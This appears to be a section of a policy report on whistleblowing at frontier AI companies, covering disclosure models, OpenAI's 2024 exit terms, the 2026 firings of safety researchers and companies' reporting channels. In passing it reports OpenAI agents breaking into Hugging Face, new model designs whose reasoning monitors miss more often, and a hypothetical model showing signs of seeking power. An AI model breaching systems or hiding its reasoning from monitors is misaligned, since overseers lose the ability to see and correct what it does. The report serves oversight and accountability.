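His model assumes that a committed group, the "vanguard", takes part whatever the others do, and that retaliation against each person weakens as more names are published. It also assumes that the signers outside the vanguard have the same preferences but slightly different impressions of how favourable conditions are, including how many people are likely to take part.

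In Cashman's numerical example, speaking publicly is worth 0.4 to each person, and the harm each speaker suffers from retaliation is 1 minus the share of the group that speaks. Speaking is therefore worthwhile only if at least 60 per cent do it. He rates conditions from 0 to 1. At 0.63, the vanguard makes up about 48 per cent of the group and another 22 per cent might join. If those potential joiners expect one another to stay silent, each expects a harm of 0.52 from speaking, so they all stay silent. If they expect one another to join, the expected harm is 0.30, so they all speak.

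The different impressions determine which outcome occurs. In the model, a person on the margin treats every level of participation, from none to all, as equally likely, and she takes part if doing so leaves her better off on average. With an open letter, that average includes the cases in which she signs and too few others follow, leaving her exposed. The contract removes the exposure in those cases but adds a small cost of signing, which Cashman sets at 0.02. As a result, people join an open letter when conditions are better than 0.643 and the contract when they are better than 0.618.

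At 0.63, then, 48 per cent of the group would sign an open letter, while the contract would produce a list of 70 per cent. The gain is large but occurs only between 0.618 and 0.643. Above that range, people would have signed the open letter anyway. Just below it, the contract does worse because it fails and the names even of the vanguard, who would have spoken openly, stay secret. They could still speak afterwards, but the delay would matter if a launch were days away.

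The contract works only if the vanguard is large enough, in good conditions, to reach the threshold alone. Otherwise, in a very large group, nobody outside the vanguard signs, because one more signature can't trigger publication but still has a downside for the signer. In a small safety team, a single signature can be decisive, and Cashman treats this case separately.

Signers must also trust the administrator, who might be collecting names for the employer. Cashman's formula for how much trust they need implies that, in the same example, the contract loses its advantage over an open letter if signers see more than about a 1.6 per cent chance of betrayal. This limit is low because the advantage was small to begin with and a leaked list would do great harm to the people on it. Encryption that requires several trustees to act together could reduce the risk, but Cashman's proposed design still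 has to be built and audited. The threshold has to rise by the number of signers who might publicly withdraw.

The argument depends on signers being safer in a larger group. If an employer can punish the fiftieth signer as easily as the first, the contract adds a burden and no benefit. Cashman suggests Wells Fargo, the US bank where staff complained internally about sales pressure, as a possible application, but he notes that the public records don't establish that a larger group would have protected its members. He proposes several experiments that could test the theory but reports none.

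Employees face the volunteer's dilemma when one report is enough, or when only the first person to report receives a reward. One report can be enough if, for example, an engineer has a log that proves misconduct by itself. Collective disclosure suits cases that rest on testimony, because a lone witness is easy to dismiss.

### When colleagues do not support a report

In Cashman's model, additional names protect a whistleblower by weakening retaliation. In Ercole's hospital model, colleagues who stay silent lower q instead. An employee sees a violation and decides whether to report it. Each colleague then forms a slightly inaccurate impression of how serious it is and supports the report, stays out of it, or works against it. Managers see how much support the report has and accept or reject it.

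If nobody works against the report, colleagues support it only when the violation seems more serious than a cutoff:

cutoff = [k + h + L × s/(1 − s)] ÷ B

Here k is the trouble of giving evidence, and h is the expected harm to a witness whose own conduct comes under investigation. L is what a supporter loses, compared with someone who stayed silent, if managers reject the report, and B is the credit a supporter earns for each unit of seriousness if they accept it. Finally, s is the share of colleagues whose support managers require.

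For example, if k is 1, h is 3, L is 2 and B is 1, the cutoff is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 when managers want support from half of the colleagues, and 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 when they want it from three-quarters. An amnesty for witnesses would reduce h to zero and lower either cutoff by 3. The whistleblower's job protection doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only rR in her own decision.

Some colleagues go further and build a case against the whistleblower through complaints and incident reports. Ercole argues that this is easier to deter than silence, because the documents show who wrote them. If later exposure is likely enough and its consequences severe enough, joining such a campaign is irrational even for someone sure that it would succeed. Organised groups are harder to deter, because in the model a large enough group is certain to get the report rejected. However, its members risk heavier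 consequences if someone later uncovers their plan. Ercole cites an employment tribunal's finding that the chairman and three directors of a hospital trust conspired to remove a chief executive who had made protected disclosures, in an operation they called "Project Countess".

Rejecting reports can also make managers more likely to reject later ones. A new manager inherits a file that records a complaint as "unsubstantiated" but not whether anyone investigated it. Suppose 80 per cent of reports are genuine in a hospital with a good reporting culture and 20 per cent in one with a bad culture, and the manager believes that half of all reports were properly investigated. Each "unsubstantiated" entry then multiplies the manager's odds that the culture is good by (1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or two-thirds. After five such entries, a manager who began with even odds would put the chance of a good culture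 at about 12 per cent and be readier to reject the sixth report. A company board whose members change every few years could make the same mistake. Ercole proposes publishing how each named hospital trust dealt with every report and what happened afterwards.

In this model, a report succeeds only if the employee is willing to make it, enough colleagues support it, and no campaign against her succeeds. A reform that fixes one of these conditions has no effect while another is still unmet. Ercole uses this to explain why decades of British legislation to protect whistleblowers have produced so little improvement.

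The explanation fits the record of repeated hospital inquiries, but Ercole built the model to explain that record and has not measured the quantities in the model. He treats management as a single decision-maker and colleagues as alike apart from their private impressions. The model covers one round of decisions, so it does not describe the few disputes that turn into years of litigation. It also leaves out alliances between managers and other staff, which Ercole says it would need to represent Project Countess properly.

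## How companies discourage disclosure: contracts, equity and dismissal

An employer can discourage disclosure by writing a penalty for it into a contract before anyone has something to disclose. OpenAI did this until 2024 in the exit documents it gave departing staff.

The method depended on equity, which makes up much of an employee's pay at AI companies. Equity vests in stages, meaning that the employee comes to own a portion of it after working for a set period. At a start-up such as OpenAI, it can be worth far more than a salary. A person who resigns normally keeps the vested equity and loses the rest.

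OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a document that contained a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement agreement, in which they promised not to criticise the company publicly. According to *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, an article in the Croatian business magazine Lider, the promise lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all of their vested equity, which they had already earned. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but Lider describes this threat to vested equity as unusual.

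Companies that want a departing employee's silence more often offer extra money for it, so an employee who refuses is no poorer than before. Under OpenAI's terms, an employee who refused was worse off. The engineer in the earlier example, who estimated a 60 per cent chance of retaliation, needed V + W to exceed $4.8 million. A former employee who criticises the company publicly can't hide who she is. If she expects the company to enforce the contract, r is close to 1 and the threshold rises to nearly $8 million.

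Because people who signed the agreement were not allowed to mention it, outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed, and job applicants could not find out what OpenAI would ask of them when they left.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and what OpenAI withdrew

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, and that he gave up his equity to remain free to criticise it. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

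Because Kokotajlo had not signed, he was also free to confirm publicly what people could lose by refusing. A secret agreement of this kind silences only those who sign it, so the company depends on nearly everyone signing.

Once the terms were public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and said the company was changing it. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that OpenAI also said it would release former employees from the non-disparagement agreements. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the company's change of course to press coverage and note that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI responded quickly, probably because the terms were hard to defend and easy to drop.

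OpenAI kept its power to dismiss people and sue them for breach of confidence. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged a more serious restriction in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to a whistleblower's reward. Federal securities rules forbid employers from impeding reports to the SEC. If the allegation is right, the agreements eliminated the reward for reporting, and staff could not report confidentially without breaking a contract.

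### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They were seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one former and one current Google DeepMind employee, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024).

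The signatories asked AI companies to do four things:

- Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism.
- Create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators.
- Support open criticism by staff, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
- Refrain from retaliating against people who go public after the official channels have failed.

Together these demands amount to a bargain in which a company that builds a trustworthy channel can expect staff to use it before they talk to the press. The last demand is the weak point because it leaves open who decides that the channels have failed. An employee may sincerely believe that nobody listened when her managers considered her warning and disagreed with it.

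OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate" was crucial and stressed that its employees had the right to criticise it openly, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. Some evidence suggests that they could do so by 2026. Before OpenAI dismissed him that autumn, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. The blogger thezvi reproduces his post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

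### The dismissal of January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Her dismissal followed a leave of absence, according to *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* (Landymore).

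Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to the launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with them. Her objection may have been ordinary dissent about a lawful product rather than whistleblowing. Nobody has published evidence that settles whether the discrimination complaint was sound. Employers usually keep such complaints confidential to protect the person who made them, which also prevents outsiders from testing the stated reason for her departure.

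### The dismissals of October 2026

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

The case began with a technical dispute over how much of their reasoning AI models should write down. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, to see what a model is doing. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, that argued for preserving researchers' ability to do this. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer and write less of it down.

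Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one with some colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July, and it had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

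On 1 September the news site The Information published an article claiming that a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's latest model, more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

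OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, and said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

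The researchers say they received no written explanation and were told different reasons. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told "verbally" that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The company later said it had no problem with the access itself.

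All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Critics focused on the timing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord only two days earlier that committed the company to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three people it dismissed had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

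Their letter also described an earlier warning that the *New York Times* reported. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, internal reports about monitoring had a low q at OpenAI even when the danger was real.

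### Which account the evidence favours

OpenAI has still not identified the information or the further breach of trust. The public also doesn't know how many other employees used Signal for work, or how the three differed from the others investigators questioned. As of late November, no news outlet had reported a lawsuit by any of the three, so no court had ordered the company to produce its evidence.

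The broadest accusation, that OpenAI punished the researchers for their opinions, is hard to reconcile with how it treated other critics. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the researchers' letter, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. Wang was one of them, but there are no reports that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing. While still employed at OpenAI, Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone.

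A narrower and more plausible accusation is that OpenAI tolerates opinions but punishes contact with outsiders who can check its claims. This fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. It also fits the company's account, since a secret about model design would most likely leak through such contacts. Both sides agree that the conversations took place, but they disagree about whether OpenAI had authorised them and whether any secrets were shared. OpenAI holds most of the documents that could settle these questions.

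### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Timing is usually the first clue that a dismissal was retaliatory. If an accountant with a clean record reports a fraud in March and loses her job in April, the timing is suspicious. Timing is weaker evidence for safety researchers and policy executives, who raise objections all the time as part of their job. If a company dismisses one of them for any reason, the dismissal will follow soon after an objection.

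The stated reason for a dismissal can be true even when the dismissal is retaliatory. Suppose a thorough search of phones and laptops would show that 30 per cent of staff had broken a rule. A company that searched only its ten most troublesome employees would find about three violations and could dismiss those employees for real misconduct, while the 30 per cent of quieter employees who had also broken a rule kept their jobs. The retaliation would lie in the choice of whom to search, which a dismissal letter would not mention. OpenAI had an innocent explanation for its choice, because it was looking for a leak about model design and these researchers were in contact with the person it suspected.

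Comparing dismissed employees with others who did the same thing can reveal the motive, but only the employer has the information needed. Suppose a company dismissed three of the 40 employees who used Signal for work, and all three were outspoken critics. If ten of the 40 were critics, a random choice would produce three critics only about 1 per cent of the time (10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38), so the dismissals would be strong evidence of retaliation. If 30 were critics, it would happen 41 per cent of the time, and the evidence would be weak. The second case is quite possible among people who regularly talk to outside safety groups.

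Companies can also have mixed motives for a dismissal. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. By his own account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman. Sharing the document may have been both a breach and a convenient reason to dismiss him, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

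An employee who proves why they were dismissed may still lose. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but that he knows of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. On that view, OpenAI could openly dismiss someone for talking to METR without permission. Korbak's claim is different because he believes he was really dismissed for raising a concern internally about monitoring. An internal concern can be a protected disclosure if it meets a statute's other conditions, but he would still have to show that it caused his dismissal.

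OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and a company also has some reason to avoid explaining itself in writing, because anything it writes could become evidence against it. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold them from the three people concerned, who say they still don't know what they did wrong.

The silence also affects the employees who remain. Staff who don't know which act led to a dismissal can't avoid just that act and keep speaking about everything else, so their safest course is to avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid both to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter, but one would expect this reaction after an unexplained dismissal, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

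### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have secrets worth keeping, including model weights and designs that result from very expensive research. Theft is a real danger. According to The Free Press Journal, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms weeks before the October dismissals.

Companies that invite outside scrutiny also withhold some information from their reviewers. In October Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with them. It excluded several categories of information, including model architectures, because it thought the risk of a leak was too high. Bullock, who helps legislators design whistleblower laws, thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups.

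Users have an interest in confidentiality too. An employee who investigates misuse of a chatbot may read private conversations about illness, debts or a failing marriage, and the people who wrote them never agreed to publication. Colleagues also need room to suggest bad ideas and admit mistakes. OpenAI's research leaders said that debates inside the company are "often spirited and highly critical", and that they cannot do their work "without a high degree of trust". An engineer who expects her remarks to reach a journalist may not voice her doubts about a test result.

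These arguments justify banning staff from taking weights, code, unpublished designs or users' data out of the company without permission, and dismissing those who do. They also support requiring staff to discuss sensitive work on approved systems. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also destroy the record that could show whether a secret was passed on. In this case the lack of a record hurt the researchers too, since the deleted messages might have cleared them.

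The need to protect trade secrets does not justify OpenAI's 2024 exit terms. A non-disparagement agreement covers opinions and facts that are already public, so it protects a company's reputation even when no secret is at stake. The ban on mentioning the agreement kept only the agreement itself secret. A company also does not need to threaten to take away pay that people have already earned, because it can sue anyone who reveals a trade secret. A ban on confidential reports to a regulator is just as hard to defend, since a competent agency can examine a danger without publishing the design behind it.

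The hard cases are those in which a company's secret is also the source of the danger. Astra's design was valuable to competitors, and the researchers were concerned that such designs make models harder to monitor. A rule that treats everything about architecture as secret would prevent anyone outside from learning of the danger. Often, though, a person can describe the danger without revealing the method. A regulator could use the statement "This model shows less of its reasoning than the last one, and our monitors miss more," which would be of little use to a rival. Koch notes that OpenAI's own published document on Astra describes the model as harder to monitor. Balesni's proposal, with company secrets removed, was another attempt to separate the danger from the secret.

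Companies can also give the information to outsiders who are bound by contract to protect it. On 16 November OpenAI signed such agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are a sensible way to protect a design without hiding a danger. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

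The rules on conversations with staff are harder to justify. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that they have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. But the assessors have already agreed to keep secrets, so the rule adds little protection for model designs. It mainly prevents employees from warning Apollo about OpenAI without OpenAI finding out.

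## Where a report goes and what is done with it

An employee who can't approach outside assessors in confidence can still report a danger within the company. She usually starts with her manager, who can fix the problem, pass the report on or ignore it. She may also be able to use a hotline, which sends the report to a compliance, legal or human resources team. That team decides whether to investigate and whether to inform a committee of the board. Anyone who handles the report can stop it, including people whose work she is criticising.

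If a manager, a compliance officer and a senior executive in turn each passed on 70 per cent of the genuine warnings they received, only about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) would reach the board. If employees also wrote directly to a director who read half of the letters, the figure would rise to about two-thirds (1 − 0.66 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67). A second route is therefore valuable even if it is unreliable, as long as the same people don't control both.

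### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI has published the most detailed reporting policy of any frontier developer. The 12 January version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

OpenAI may investigate reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of its AI policies. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, check the investigating team for conflicts of interest and give the employee an update within 30 days. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or a policy, then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. In serious cases OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

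A safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm. OpenAI's Compliance team reviews it with subject-matter experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If so, Compliance can close the matter. Otherwise it can refer the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal committee that reviews test results and recommends safeguards) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

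The review therefore examines how the company made a decision, and may never consider whether the decision was safe. Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives dangerous help with making a pathogen, and executives read her results but approve the release. Compliance could close her report without anyone looking at the results again. OpenAI has some reason to work this way, since experts disagree about such results and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. But the process gives the tester little help if the executives themselves are at fault.

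The choice of route can also decide what happens to a report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. The company lists non-compliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern, but classes an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. If a team skips a required test, the right route therefore depends on whether it did so on purpose. The employee reporting it may not know, and Compliance would have to choose a route before anyone had investigated.

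OpenAI's board has enough power to act on a report that reaches it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the board can reverse management's decisions and that its safety committee can demand information. However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, found no appeal procedure and no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, according to its assessment *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

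### What independence requires

The people who receive a report should not work for those it may accuse. OpenAI's reporting channels used to run through its legal team, which, as Transformer pointed out, would also defend the company against a whistleblower's claim. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by lawyers, because a company's lawyers must serve the company and do not have to tell the government about a complaint. OpenAI has since given its Compliance team the central role. AIWI welcomed the change but could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal team and the executives.

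The recipients also need the power to investigate senior people. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some companies said that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. An investigator with that authority may still hesitate to use it against an executive who sets her pay.

Anthropic's arrangement has a clearer conflict of interest. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. This officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to Stelling and colleagues, the officer also approves decisions to train and deploy models. An employee who thinks a launch broke the rules may therefore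 have to report it to the person who approved the launch.

Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead. In the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic had promised a way for such reports to reach at least one board member. Even if the president is also a director, she is an executive who works alongside the officer. A director with no job at the company would be more independent.

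### Internal audit and ethics boards

Companies in other industries often have an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, not management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that such a team at an AI developer could also receive whistleblowers' reports. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so an auditor who answers to the board can tell them what the executives leave out. Because the auditor is still an employee, a researcher can show the auditor confidential results without taking them outside the company.

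In Schuett's example, an engineer believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire him if he speaks up. Internal audit could take the case to the board, which has authority over the research lead. Internal audit could also examine the company's conduct without waiting for a complaint, by attending meetings, interviewing staff and checking whether teams follow the published safety framework.

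Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often influence auditors informally, and that few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor who doesn't understand a test result may have to ask the team that produced it. For now, internal audit of AI risks is mostly a proposal. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and seven, including OpenAI's and Meta's, received zero for internal audit. Microsoft's scored highest, at 50 per cent, because the company's independent internal audit covers it. It was unclear, however, whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may have auditors whom its framework doesn't mention.

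An ethics board could also receive reports. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that its members could take a report to the directors and advise the whistleblower on legal help, or even on going to a government agency or the press. An external board, bound to the company by contract, could do this while keeping the information confidential. Employees would have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member would need experience with whistleblowing cases. Schuett and colleagues call the role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

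Employees have some reason to be wary of such boards, given their record. Google shut down an external advisory council a week after announcing it, because of objections to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the ethics board's 11 members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan, but a board that management can bypass on a major product is unlikely to protect an engineer who reports a concern.

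Directors may also have something to lose from a report, particularly if they approved the conduct it describes. They then have a reason to find it unconvincing or to spend little on investigating it, so directors who took no part in the decision should handle the report.

### What the companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their reporting policies. Of the six companies it tracked (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral), only OpenAI had published its policy. One unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

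Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, which reduced the number of companies yet to publish one to four. The policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and other misconduct falls under documents that Anthropic had not released. AIWI described Anthropic as the first AI company to publish a policy without a scandal or regulatory pressure, although SB 53, which requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, took effect two weeks later. In late January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published their policies.

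The table compares the public commitments of five of these companies and Microsoft, which AIWI did not track.

| Company | What is public | Who may report | Anonymous reports | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, interns, agents and contractors | Yes | If Compliance refers the report |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Employees, directors and apparently some research partners | Yes | Promised for reports about the responsible officer |
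| Microsoft | Reference to existing channels in its safety framework | Not specified there | Yes | Not specified there |
| xAI | Commitment to protect whistleblowers in its safety framework | Employees | Not specified there | Not specified there |
| Google DeepMind | Fragments at most | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Fragments at most | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's current policy is a clear improvement on the three-page version it published in October 2024. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the earlier version and found that the new one at least partly met eight. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations. The policy still has gaps. For example, it has no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders, and only its terms for the European Union require OpenAI to get a whistleblower's consent before revealing her identity.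 AIWI noted that OpenAI may follow some of these practices without writing them down.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That is a weak reason, because the policy also matters to people considering a job at xAI and to members of the public who depend on its employees to raise the alarm. Trade secrets don't justify withholding it either, because a reporting policy describes procedures and rights.

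None of the companies AIWI tracks publishes regular figures on how many reports it receives, how many it upholds or how many of the people who made them later leave. Anthropic has come closest, by informally giving METR some information about the use of its channel and committing to monitor it. By comparison, AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study in which 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

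Without such figures, employees have to judge a channel by rumour. In AIWI's interviews, many current and former AI employees did not know about or understand their company's channel. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal reporting, which would let them guess who was thinking of making a report. AIWI's page doesn't give the number of interviews, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

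The details in an anonymous report can also reveal who wrote it, even without a technical breach. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify someone who reports anonymously through its hotline, and it can exchange messages with that person. But if only four people ran a safety test, a detailed complaint about it narrows the suspects to those four. A vaguer complaint would protect the employee better, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate one that is too vague.

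### Whether internal reporting helps

The largest study of internal reporting, Stubben and Welch (2020), analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, according to the summary on AIWI's campaign page. This suggests that the number of reports partly reflects how willing employees are to speak, since if it reflected only the amount of wrongdoing, firms with more reports should also have more fines. Executives should therefore not treat an unused hotline as good news.

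The study doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits. Honest managers may encourage reports and also break fewer laws, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. Fines and lawsuits also measure only harms that the law already recognises, so they can't show whether an internal report would stop a dangerous but lawful release.

Reporting internally may help the company but expose the employee to retaliation. According to AIWI, about 75 per cent of the people who received awards from the SEC by 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These are different groups, but if both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation (0.95/0.75 ÷ 0.05/0.25 ≈ 6.3). The true ratio could be quite different, though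 some gap is likely because an employer can't punish someone for a confidential tip it never hears about.

### Regulators and legislators

OpenAI tells staff that they may report to regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures without informing the company first. It doesn't list journalists or private safety organisations, and it classes unauthorised disclosures to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The company's objection to the three dismissed researchers' use of Signal therefore had a written basis, although the policy doesn't show whether the company had authorised their conversations.

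California's attorney general accepts reports about breaches of SB 53 and about potentially catastrophic safety issues. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague frameworks add to this uncertainty. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain situations, but by August it had changed the text to "may notify". An employee who reported a failure to notify would have had a strong case before the change but would have almost no case after it. A general law enforcement office may also lack staff who can tell a serious test result from a routine one.

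In Europe, insiders can report to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 the office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets staff reply without learning who sent them. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice must also give the office their safety frameworks, so its staff can compare a report with what the company promised. The tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act therefore covers more of what insiders fear than an ordinary fraud statute would.

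The SEC has experienced investigators and can impose large penalties, but it enforces securities law and has no general power over unsafe models. An engineer could report that executives had misled investors about a model's safety. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements suited the SEC because it concerned people's freedom to report to the agency. A complaint about a skipped biosecurity test would be much harder to fit within its remit, and staff might set it aside however alarming it was.

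Congress can take up almost any subject. Within weeks of the OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint, Senator Chuck Grassley had seen their letter to the SEC's chairman and written to Sam Altman that the company's agreements might be stifling protected disclosures (Grassley, 1 August 2024). Legislators can also hold hearings, compel testimony if a committee agrees, and change the law. They can't order a company to halt a launch without passing legislation. A member who wants publicity may also release details that make the source easy to identify.

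### Journalists and outside experts

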